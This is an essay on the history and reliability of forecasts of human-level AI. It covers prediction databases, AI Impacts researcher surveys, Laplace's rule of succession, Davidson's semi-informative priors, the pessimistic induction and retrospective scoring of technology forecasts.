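To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, and the year given a 50 per cent probability if there was one. When someone had predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used the date unchanged. These rules are reasonable, but the single years leave out a lot of uncertainty. McCarthy said in 1977 that AI would take "five to 500 years", and the midpoint of that range is the year 2229.

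The forecasters' predictions often differed by 50 years. The most common prediction was that AI was about 20 years away, which is the evidence behind the joke that it is always 20 years in the future. But only 34 of the 95 predictions (36 per cent) put it between 16 and 25 years ahead.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a rival theory, that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of these put AI within five years of the expected death, so they rejected the theory.

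Their most damaging claim was that expertise made no difference to predictions of when AI would arrive. They reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions put its arrival 16 to 25 years away. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern.

The comparison with failed predictions was weak from the start, because there were only 15 of them and only fairly short-range forecasts could have failed by 2012. The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be even weaker.

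### A misread spreadsheet column

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, noticed that the published data did not record who was an expert. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that a label for how a prediction was made had probably been mistaken for a label for who was an expert. Eight columns in the spreadsheet recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a prediction, for example by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One column, "expert authority", seems to have covered both experts who relied on their intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on the opinions of experts. Exactly 62 predictions carried this label, matching the number of supposed experts, and the other 33 matched the number of supposed non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake.

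As a result, Good, Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and the AI researchers Rodney Brooks and Jürgen Schmidhuber each counted as an expert for one prediction and a non-expert for another. Ben Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, was classed as a non-expert, while Darrach, the journalist from *Life*, was classed as an expert.

Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by the kind of person who had made them.

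| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

He warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", but the groups' predictions no longer look alike. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict AI in 10 to 25 years. They may have known more about the problem, or people who already thought AGI was near may have been more likely to work on it. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or whose predictions were accurate. The correction therefore removes the evidence that experts predict no better than anyone else, but it doesn't show that they predict better.

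Every group except "others" still tended to predict dates about 20 years away. Armstrong and colleagues repeated the mistaken claim in their 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, two years before Grace published the correction.

### Who got into the collection

An average of published predictions is informative about AI experts only if the collection represents them. Muehlhauser sorted 65 individual forecasts from an edited version of the database and found that about 70 per cent came from three groups. Five were by the earliest AI scientists. Another 18 were by futurists who got to know one another in the 1990s, largely through mailing lists about transhumanism and the technological singularity. A further 23 came from interviews that the transhumanist Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. (Muehlhauser gives 29 for the remainder, but a total of 65 leaves only 19.)

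Kruel interviewed a varied group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the historian Richard Carrier and Shane Legg. But most of the interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website created by the Singularity Institute, which had also paid for the database. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had been active on one of the futurists' mailing lists. The collectors gathered the forecasts that were easiest for them to find, and Muehlhauser suspects that people with contacts in machine learning would have assembled a rather different set.

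This selection limits what the collection can show about the field's past. More than 60 per cent of the forecasts came from the 1990s futurists and Kruel's interviewees, and only five came from the founders whose failed forecasts people usually have in mind. Many of the forecasts were for dates still in the future when Armstrong and Sotala studied them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

A survey avoids some of these problems because it also reaches people who would never have published a date. Muehlhauser knew of no other survey between Michie's and 2005. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts for probabilities. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075.

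AI Impacts has since run four much larger surveys under Grace's leadership. They define high-level machine intelligence as AI that can, without help, do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. The machines that Simon forecast for 1980 would not have met it, because he expected people to remain better suited to some jobs. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the year by which researchers saw a 50 per cent chance of reaching this goal.

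| Survey taken in | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The expected date hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 12 years earlier in a single year. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, which is a likely reason for the jump. The wait in the last column fell from 45 years to 18, so researchers have not always thought AI was 20 years away. Good's dates, however, had moved later, and the median wait in 2016 was about as long as the one implied by Michie's 1972 survey.

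The surveys are fairly easy to compare because the questions stayed almost identical. Another group surveyed researchers in 2019, but AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of that data as not directly comparable because the 2019 survey changed the wording, including the definition of the goal. AI Impacts did change whom it invited. In 2016 and 2022 it invited researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it expanded to six publication venues. That might explain part of the jump in 2023, but it cannot explain the five-year shift that followed, because the 2024 survey used the same six venues.

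The median date also does not show how uncertain the researchers were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey of 2,778 respondents, whose combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that each respondent supplied only a few pairs of years and probabilities. Analysts have to use judgement both to fit a curve to each person's answers and to combine the curves.

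The wording of the question makes an even bigger difference. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines could do every task, and others when they could do every occupation. In 2024 the 50 per cent date was 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations. The 56-year gap is puzzling, because a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the question about occupations also requires companies to deploy the machines. But AI Impacts' definition requires only that such machines could be built. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. Because of this gap, anyone who quotes 2042 as the date AI researchers expect should also say which question it answers. The direction of change is more certain, since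 the date for occupations also moved earlier, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024.

Low response rates may also have skewed the results. About 15 per cent of the people invited took part in 2023 and about 10 per cent in 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the invitations described the topic vaguely and offered payment so that people with strong opinions about AI risk would not dominate. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to respond in 2023, and those who responded expected high-level machine intelligence earlier. The 2024 survey probably also under-represented staff at the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Sarma and colleagues note that some leaders of those companies expect AGI within one to four years. A more representative sample might therefore have given an earlier date, though that date would not necessarily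 have been more accurate. Grace advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

The 2024 answers were also old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. It had collected them in December 2024, and AI had advanced a great deal since then.

In a newer and much smaller poll, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers in the first nine days of October 2026, according to Playtech's Romanian news report *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, 24 per cent expected it within two years and 19 per cent in three to five years. Only 4 per cent thought it could never be built.

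These figures do not mean that the median date has jumped from 2042 to the next few years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its original training, at least as well as a well-trained person. A system could meet that definition and still be worse or more expensive than people at many jobs. Of the respondents, 52 per cent thought AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 19 per cent thought current methods are enough.

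## What follows from repeated failure

People who know the record of AI forecasts often conclude that today's forecasts of human-level AI will fail. They reason that forecasts of its early arrival have failed whenever their date passed, and that today's forecasts come from the same kind of process, in which hopeful researchers extrapolate from their latest results. This is an induction, an inference from observed cases to unobserved ones, and such inferences often work well. For example, if a builder has missed five deadlines, it would be unwise to plan around the sixth.

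### One fact reported many times

The old forecasts that AGI would exist by a certain date did fail. But until AGI arrives, every such forecast whose date has passed must be wrong, whether the forecaster reasoned well or badly. The builder's record is more informative because he has had several jobs and could have finished some of them on time. AGI can arrive only once, and its arrival would end the run of failures.

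The failed forecasts also overlap as evidence. If human-level AI did not exist in 2010, then every forecast of it for 1980, 1993 or 2004 was wrong. A list of fifty such forecasts therefore tells us little more about human-level AI than that it has not happened yet. Twice as many published predictions in the 1960s would have made the list longer without putting human-level AI any further away.

Any goal that people reach later than they predicted has a record of failed predictions until they reach it. Every forecast that powered aeroplane flight would arrive before 17 December 1903 was wrong, and the Wright brothers flew on that day. The alchemists had a similar record of failure in trying to turn lead into gold, and their methods never worked. A sceptic who had predicted every year since 1956 that AGI would not arrive in the next twelve months would have been right 70 times in a row, but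 a sceptic about flight could have had a similar run until 1903.

A list of failures can still be evidence about the forecasters. If most researchers in a field predicted success by dates that have since passed without it, they were too optimistic as a group, and listeners should discount the next date they give. But a list of failed forecasts can't establish this on its own, because it leaves out the researchers who did not expect early success.

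Imagine a committee that decides each year whether AGI is less than ten years away. It answers yes 95 per cent of the time when that is true and 5 per cent of the time when it is false. Over 60 years in which AGI is always at least ten years away, the committee should wrongly answer yes about three times. Someone who looked only at those answers would think the committee worthless, because they would miss the evidence of its skill, which is that it correctly answered no in the other 57 or so years.

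Real AI researchers did worse than this committee, but most of those surveyed in 1972 did not expect early success. The same person can even seem optimistic or cautious depending on which remarks are quoted. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell counts Claude Shannon among the early optimists because he said in 1961 that he confidently expected something close to the robots of science fiction within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser's history presents him as cautious, partly because of other remarks from the same year.

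### The rule of succession

If the number of failed forecasts is weak evidence of how close AGI is, the length of time without AGI may be better evidence. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to turn such a record into a probability. He imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen every day so far, and asked how likely it is to rise tomorrow. Using the share of past days with a sunrise as the probability gives 100 per cent, which is far too confident after only three days.

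Laplace assumed that every day has the same unknown chance of a sunrise, and that at the start every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. His answer, the rule of succession, is that after s successes in n trials, the chance of success on the next trial is

(s + 1) / (n + 2).

One can think of this as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record before working out the share of successes.

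To apply the rule to AGI, we can treat each year since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 as a trial. There have been 70 failures and no successes, so the chance for the next year is 1 in 72, or about 1.4 per cent. If that year fails as well, the chance for the following year falls to 1 in 73, and so on. The chance that all of the next ten years fail is

71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81.

The chance of another ten years without AGI is about 88 per cent, which leaves a 12 per cent chance of AGI within ten years. More generally, after n failures and no successes, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials is m / (n + m + 1). By this formula, the chance of AGI reaches 50 per cent after another 71 years.

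A calendar year is only one possible kind of trial. Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a year of research now contains far more attempts. A trial could instead be a fixed amount of work, such as one researcher working for one year. If the amount of work done each year doubles at a steady rate, each doubling period contains about as much work as all the earlier periods together, just as 8 is about the sum of 1, 2 and 4. So if n trials have failed so far, the next doubling period will contain about n more. The formula then gives the chance of success in that period as n / (2n + 1), which is almost exactly 50 per cent when n is large.

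How soon that period ends depends on how fast the field is growing. Tom Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), cites average growth of 11.4 per cent a year in peer-reviewed AI papers over two decades. At that pace, work doubles about every six and a half years. If research had always grown that fast and continued to do so, the rule would give AGI a 66 per cent chance within ten years, compared with 12 per cent when we count calendar years, even though both calculations use the same historical record.

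The length of a trial makes much less difference. If we divide the 70 years into 840 months, the chance for the next ten years is 12.5 per cent, hardly more than before. The answer changes a lot only when we define trials by the amount of work done instead of by time.

Counting work has the strange consequence that a long run of failures can leave the forecast unchanged. If AI research grew 11.4 per cent a year, its total would have doubled about eleven times since 1956. The rule would have given AGI roughly an even chance of arriving during each doubling, and after eleven failures it would still give roughly an even chance for the next. As Davidson points out, a person who counted this way would be just as confident after a thousand years of exponential growth without success. Each failure lowers the estimated chance per researcher-year, but the growing number of researchers cancels the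 effect.

Counting years has the opposite fault, because it treats 1957, when the field had hardly begun, as no worse an opportunity than 2026. The rule of succession doesn't specify which way of counting is right. To decide, we need some idea of how research leads to AGI, which the record of failure does not provide.

### Davidson's repair of the rule

Davidson applied Laplace's rule to the 64 years without AGI up to 2020 and got a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. He thought this was too high because the rule implausibly gives the first trial a 50 per cent chance of success. People already knew in 1956 that ambitious research rarely succeeds in its first year. Someone who applied the rule at Dartmouth that year, with each trial lasting a year, would have put the chance of AGI at 50 per cent within one year and 91 per cent within ten. The ten-year figure would have been 83 per cent with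 two-year trials and 99 per cent with one-month trials.

Davidson therefore treated Laplace's rule as one member of a family of rules. Choosing a member means setting four inputs.

| Input | What it controls | Laplace's rule, applied to AGI | Davidson's main choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | How easy AGI seemed before anyone tried | 1/2 | 1/300 for a calendar year |
| Virtual successes | How strongly the estimate resists new failures | 1 | 1 |
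| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | Mostly 1956, with some weight on 2000 |
| Definition of a trial | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A year, a 1% rise in total research, or a 1% rise in the computing power used for the largest AI system |

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, then after n failures the chance of success on the next trial is

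1 / (N + n/v).

With N = 2 and v = 1, this is Laplace's rule for an unbroken run of failures. The virtual successes are imaginary successes added to the record at the start, and their number represents confidence in the first estimate. In an example from Epoch AI's guide to the model, *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), someone starts with a yearly chance of 1 in 100 and then sees 100 failures. With one virtual success, the estimate falls to 1 in 200, but with ten it falls only to 1 in 110.

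To choose the first-trial probability, Davidson looked at several classes of comparable projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies and discoveries that scientific fields had achieved, with a median completion time of 75 years, and tried to adjust for having selected successes. He also considered how rarely a technology transforms work and society, which suggested a chance below 1 in 130 a year. Notable mathematical conjectures, which he thought were the least relevant class, had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in any year. He preferred values between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and settled on 1 in 300, but called all of these arguments fairly weak.

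With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 4 per cent if each trial is a calendar year. It rises to 8 per cent if each trial is a 1 per cent increase in all the AI research ever done. Steady growth produces the same number of these increases each year, so this definition avoids the strange consequence of counting researcher-years one by one. When Davidson counted increases in computing power instead, his central estimate was 15 per cent. He combined the three approaches, allowed for an initial 10 per cent chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 per cent by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1 to 18 per cent.

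The start date matters less if early years count for less than recent ones. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, so a critic could start counting failures in 5000 BC. If every year counts equally, this lowers the chance of success by 2036 to about 0.2 per cent, but a year in the Bronze Age offered less opportunity than a year in the computer age. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted as between 139 and 220 trials, and the resulting estimates were mostly between 1 and 7 per cent.

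His most useful result for the argument from failure is that repeated failure barely lowers an estimate that was already low. After 64 failures, a yearly chance of 1 in 2 falls to 1 in 66, but 1 in 300 falls only to 1 in 364, and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,064. Decades without AGI therefore count heavily against people who expected it quickly, but barely affect the views of people who always expected it to take centuries. A sceptic who gives AGI a 1 per cent chance by 2036 bases nearly all of that pessimism on an opinion about how hard the problem looked at the start.

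Repeated failure should also only slightly strengthen the suspicion that AGI is impossible. Someone who began with a 20 per cent chance that it is impossible, and otherwise used Davidson's central figure for yearly trials, should have raised that chance only to 23 per cent by 2020. Sixty-four years of failure are nearly as likely if AGI is possible but difficult as if it is impossible.

Davidson's 8 per cent is a forecast from 2021 that deliberately leaves out most of what people knew at the time. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and heard once a year how much research and computing had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. This person would know nothing about what AI systems could do, which Davidson acknowledged is the most important evidence for some people. He also calculated that his estimate should fall to 4.6 per cent if there was still no AGI by 2025. That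 reduction reflects only the years that have passed, and would be the same whether AI had improved enormously since 2020 or not at all.

A commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's guide, calls the model's result useless. The commenter argues that there is no clear-cut "first trial" at building AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability of success that also applies to every later trial. This is a serious objection because the first-trial probability influences the answer more than any other input. Nobody can say what the 1956 attempt was, or why a second attempt in 1957 had the same chance of succeeding.

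Davidson's partial answer was that one need not take the trials literally, because the inputs amount to a judgment about how long AGI would take. With one virtual success, a first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives AGI an even chance of arriving within 299 years of the start. One can ask whether that was a reasonable expectation in 1956 without identifying any trial. This gives the first-trial probability a meaning, but it also shows that the probability is an opinion about how hard the problem is, and people can reasonably disagree about it by a factor of three or more.

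Another of his calculations shows that the model leaves out how many breakthroughs are still needed. It assumes that AGI requires several breakthroughs, that people have been trying to make each of them since 1956, and that Laplace's rule applies to each one separately. If only one breakthrough remained in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 20 per cent. If three remained and their difficulties were unrelated, it would be 0.8 per cent, whether the field had started with three breakthroughs to make or with a thousand. In reality, 997 successes would suggest that the last three were also manageable, so the assumption of independence is too strong. But the number remaining still matters a great deal, and one cannot learn it by counting years without AGI.

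### The pessimistic induction

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar inference. In 1981 Larry Laudan observed that many scientific theories, such as the theory that heat is a fluid called caloric, had made successful predictions and later turned out to be false. He thought that for every successful old theory that still seems to describe real things, one could find half a dozen that do not. The pessimistic induction is the inference from this record that today's successful theories are probably false as well.

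Magnus and Callender (2004) argue in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* that this inference neglects base rates. They illustrate the mistake with a medical test that detects every case of a disease and gives a false positive for 5 per cent of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, about 51 in every 1,000 will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. A patient who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of having the disease, although the test is quite accurate. If the disease were common, a patient with the same result would be much more likely to have it.

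Successful theories of the past may have been false because success is a poor sign of truth, or because true theories were rare at the time, as the disease is in the example. In the second case, success could be a good sign of truth today if true theories are now more common. Magnus and Callender compare Laudan's method to pouring half the balls from an urn into a second urn and drawing only from the second. We can infer what is in the first urn from these draws only if the mixture is the same in both. Laudan's method similarly requires past and present theories to be alike, which is the point the two sides disagree about.

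Past failures to forecast AGI do not show that it is still far away. Every failed forecast comes from a period when AGI was further away than the forecaster thought. Forecasters may be unable to tell when AGI is near, or it may never have been near in those years, in which case even a good method could produce only false alarms. Applying this record to today's forecasts requires assuming that AGI is still far away, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

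Magnus and Callender make the same criticism of the main argument on the other side, which holds that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. An optimist about AGI might similarly argue that AI could hardly have improved so much without being close to its goal. Impressive progress does make it more likely that the goal is near. How likely depends on how often fields that progress this impressively are close to their goals, which nobody has counted.

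The philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach, in *Pessimistic Meta-Induction and the Exponential Growth of Science*, argues that past and present science differ. He measures scientific work by the number of journal articles, which has doubled every 15 to 22 years for three centuries. By his estimate, at least 95 per cent of all scientific work has been done since 1915, and at least 80 per cent since 1950. But scientists abandoned all the theories on Laudan's list more than a century ago, during the first 5 per cent of the work.

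Fahrbach redraws the timeline of science so that equal lengths stand for equal amounts of work. The famous changes of theory then fall near the beginning, followed by a long stable period. He argues that over the last 50 to 80 years scientists have had to give up hardly any of their best theories, which include evolution and the explanation of infectious diseases by bacteria and viruses. He admits that "best" is vague, and that he has yet to show in detail how more work makes theories more successful.

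He also accepts that a pessimistic induction can be reasonable within a weaker field. One review examined 49 highly cited clinical studies that reported that a treatment worked. Later studies of similar or better quality contradicted 16 per cent of them and found weaker effects for another 16 per cent. A doctor who reads a new study of this kind has good reason to think it may not hold up. Forecasting AGI looks more like clinical research than like the theory of evolution. But doctors can learn which studies were right, whereas AGI forecasters have not yet had a chance to be proved right.

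Fahrbach's critics answer that earlier generations of scientists could have argued as he does and would have been wrong, as we now know. If the amount of scientific work doubles every 20 years, 75 per cent of it always dates from the previous 40 years. That was as true in 1890 as in 2010, so it cannot make today's theories more trustworthy. Fahrbach can reply that his argument also relies on the recent stability of the best theories. But then it depends mostly on that stability, and one has to examine the theories themselves to see whether earlier scientists could have claimed the same.

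### "This time is different"

People who expect AGI soon can make Fahrbach's argument about AI research. If it has grown by 11.4 per cent a year since 1956, about two-thirds of it dates from the last ten years and less than 1 per cent from before 1970. The best-known failed forecasts came when researchers had done hardly any of the work. On this view, their failure shows only that a small field with weak computers did not reach its goal, which is unsurprising.

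The critics' answer applies here too. If AI research had grown at the same rate before 1985, about two-thirds of it would also have been less than ten years old that year. Researchers then had expert systems in industry, Japan's Fifth Generation project, the American Strategic Computing Initiative and faster computers than their predecessors. They could truthfully have said that this time was different. As Mitchell recounts, a new AI winter had set in by the end of the decade, and when she received her doctorate in 1990, people advised her not to mention artificial intelligence in job applications.

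A growing field nearly always has more people, money and computing power than ever, so these alone do not show that it is close to its goal. Something important may still have changed despite past failures, because even when people eventually reach a goal, every claim that "this time is different" is false until the last one.

To learn more from past failures, one has to look at what has changed since. Magnus and Callender distinguish wholesale arguments, which try to judge all successful theories at once, from retail arguments about a particular thing, such as atoms. Scientists decided whether atoms exist by using the theory of Brownian motion (the jiggling of tiny particles in a liquid) and the experiments that Jean Perrin reported in 1908, not by working out how many atomic theories had proved true. A retail argument about AGI would identify what made earlier attempts fail and check whether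 it is still an obstacle.

### Explaining the failures

A sceptic can use past failures to argue against today's forecasts by explaining why the earlier ones failed. If something made forecasters too hopeful in 1960 and again in 1985, and it still affects them, then today's forecasts are probably too hopeful as well. The explanation gives the sceptic a reason to think that the old and new forecasts come from the same process, instead of having to assume it.

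Knowing why earlier predictions failed also shows what evidence to watch for. In the 2023 forecast that multiplied ten probabilities (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders), Ari Allyn-Feuer reports that he rejected car makers' promises in 2016. He wrote that highly automated cars would not be close to commercial use by 2021, because roads present a long tail of unusual situations. Someone who noted only that car makers had been wrong before might have made the same forecast, but would not have known to change it if cars had begun to handle unusual situations well.

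Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, offers the fullest explanation of this kind for AI. In 2021 she argued that four fallacies had helped produce the field's cycle of confidence and disappointment. AI has changed so much since then that we need to ask whether the cause of each fallacy still operates in 2026.

One mistake is to assume that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that success at any task brings AGI closer. Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's examples include claims that the chess computer Deep Blue was the first step of an AI revolution and that the language model GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence.

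This cause has weakened because a single language model can now write programs, translate and answer questions in many fields, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. The remark about GPT-3 has held up better than the one about Deep Blue, since later models of the same kind took on much more varied work. But people still treat a result in mathematics or programming as a measure of progress in all cognitive work. Whether they are right depends on how closely an AI system's ability in those fields tracks its other cognitive abilities, which researchers can test.

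People also tend to assume that what is easy for them will be easy for machines. Hans Moravec noticed that computers could match adults at intelligence tests or draughts but not a one-year-old at perception and movement. He explained that evolution had refined these abilities over a very long time, so people use them without noticing how difficult they are. Herbert Simon left out the abilities that proved hardest to build when he thought that everything of interest in cognition took longer than a tenth of a second, about the time it takes to recognise one's mother.

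People are no more aware of their own unconscious skills than they were in 1960, so forecasters can still overlook what a job requires. This might be one reason the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys gave a much later date when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. But such skills are less of an obstacle to building AI than they were. According to Mitchell, expert systems failed because the specialists who wrote their rules relied on common sense without knowing it. A system that learns from examples can pick up a skill that nobody has described, provided the examples show it. Mitchell's list of things easy for people and hard for machines included carrying on a conversation, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following year. The list also included walking along a crowded pavement, which matters less if AGI means cognitive work.

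In 1976, Drew McDermott described another source of false confidence, which he called wishful mnemonics. If a researcher names part of a program "UNDERSTAND", he may mislead other people and himself about what it does. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it understood something. Mitchell extends the criticism to tests. After machines outscored people on benchmarks with names like "reading comprehension", the press reported that computers read better than humans. But many of these tests allowed shortcut learning, in which a system finds statistical patterns that lead to the right answers without acquiring the skill the test is named after.

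Naming programs after human abilities misleads people as much as ever. Companies sell "reasoning" models, and people commonly say that chatbots think, know and understand. These words may turn out to be accurate, but using them does not make them so. The best protection is to look at results that can be checked without relying on the name. Whether a program runs correctly or a proof is valid does not depend on whether the process that produced it deserves to be called reasoning. Work such as advice or management is harder to check, so people can still mistake a shallow ability for the one its name suggests.

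The last fallacy on Mitchell's list is that intelligence is all in the brain. Many forecasters have assumed that a computer as powerful as a brain would need only the right software to match human intelligence. Mitchell cites evidence that human thought also depends on the body. The parts of the brain that control thinking are richly connected to those that control the senses and movement, and people understand many abstract ideas through physical metaphors. She also quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who suspected that steady improvements in computer chips had given researchers a false sense of progress.

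Forecasters still make this assumption. Mitchell criticizes a report that estimated that 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second were probably enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Davidson used the same figure in one version of his model. He multiplied it by the roughly 10<sup>9</sup> seconds in 30 years to estimate the computation in a human upbringing, and assumed an even chance that AGI would arrive by the time someone used that much computation to develop an AI system. He did not literally believe this, but it helped to raise his estimate.

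It is less clear that the assumption is a mistake. Mitchell's evidence is about how people think, and a machine might do the same work in another way. She notes that chess, Go and translation proved relatively easy for machines, and the systems that did them had no bodies. If AGI requires a body, systems without one should keep failing at certain kinds of cognitive work however much computing power they have. So far the range of work they can do has kept growing, which counts against the strongest version of her claim but does not rule out a later limit.

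Where these causes still operate, they support different conclusions. Misleading names and hasty extrapolation are faults in the forecasters' reasoning. Exposing them removes a reason to expect AGI soon but gives no reason to expect it late. Mitchell's point about common sense goes further because it concerns something machines lacked. She took common sense to include a basic grasp of space, time, causes and other people, and the ability to apply past experience to new situations. In 2021 she wrote that nobody yet knew how to give these to a machine.

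Many researchers, including about half of those in the Cybernews poll, still think something essential is missing. A sceptic who agrees can look for tasks at which the best current systems fail because they lack common sense. If such tasks become harder to find each year, her case weakens, even though the list of failed forecasts is no shorter.

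## How forecasts made in advance compare with what happened

A few researchers have tried to measure how often expectations about technology in general turn out right, which the stories of flight, nuclear energy and early AI do not show. They scored collections of forecasts made up to 33 years in advance. More recently, forecasters have put probabilities on specific advances in AI, and the deadlines for many of these forecasts have passed.

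### Forecasts scored after decades

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, scored forecasts that named the year in which a technological event would happen. They counted a forecast as successful if its error was no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1980 for 1995, for example, would succeed if the event came between the middle of 1990 and the middle of 1999. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, report that about 38 per cent of these forecasts succeeded when made for up to ten years ahead, but only 14 per cent when made for longer periods. Fye and colleagues left out forecasts for more than 20 years ahead because there were so few.

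Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only its method and how far ahead it looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods gave the most accurate forecasts, but expert forecasts had the largest share of predicted events that happened at all, even if not on time. The researchers concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. If so, an eminent founder could be right that a technology is coming and still be unreliable about when. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early.

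Kott and Perconti got a much more favourable result. They searched for works from the 1990s that described the military technology of 2020 and kept five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel. They took 81 statements from these sources, one of which was that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged how far each statement had come true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average score was 0.76. A technology counted as having arrived if any country had tested a complete system, put one on sale or begun using one, even experimentally.

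Differences in the scoring rules probably explain much of the gap between 14 and 76 per cent. Kott and Perconti asked only whether a technology existed by 2020, so one that appeared in 2003 counted as a full success. Under Fye and colleagues' rule, a forecast made in 1996 for 2020 would have failed if the technology appeared in 2003, because that was too early. If Wilbur Wright's forecast of 1901 were restated as "people will be flying by 1951", it would get full marks under Kott and Perconti's rule but miss by more than thirty years under Fye and colleagues' rule.

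Their collection also contains contradictory forecasts. One is that aircraft will carry lasers able to destroy other aircraft, and another is that no laser weapons will be available on ground or air platforms. At most one can be right, so their average score cannot exceed 0.50. A similar pair concerns electromagnetic guns. These four forecasts are among only nine about direct-fire weapons, the category with the lowest score, 0.50. Kott and Perconti also removed the forecasters' caveats, so that "possible if research succeeds" became "will be available". The assessors gave their verdicts by 2018, before the deadline. Nobody counted the important technologies that the five sources failed to predict, an omission Kott and Perconti consider the most serious limitation.

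They found that statements about gathering and processing information scored 0.87 on average, against 0.65 for those about weapons, vehicles and protection. Other studies have found a similar pattern. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, but could not explain why.

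Albright's explanation was that computers and communications were already improving and getting cheaper at a steady rate in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. This makes it risky to apply the 80 per cent figure to AGI. Minsky made his failed prediction about artificial intelligence in the same year and about the same machines, but had no comparable trend in machine intelligence to extend.

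### Why the scores are hard to interpret

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed these studies to learn how far Open Philanthropy should trust forecasts of ten years or more, and concluded that they teach very little. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected automation to have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine would count if it could only pass IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. The forecast came true with Deep Blue in 1997 if chess is enough, but it failed if the machine had to be generally intelligent.

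Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were. Someone who is right half the time judged her confidence well if she gave each forecast a 50 per cent chance, but badly if she gave each one 90 per cent. In most of these exercises nobody had planned to check the answers, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

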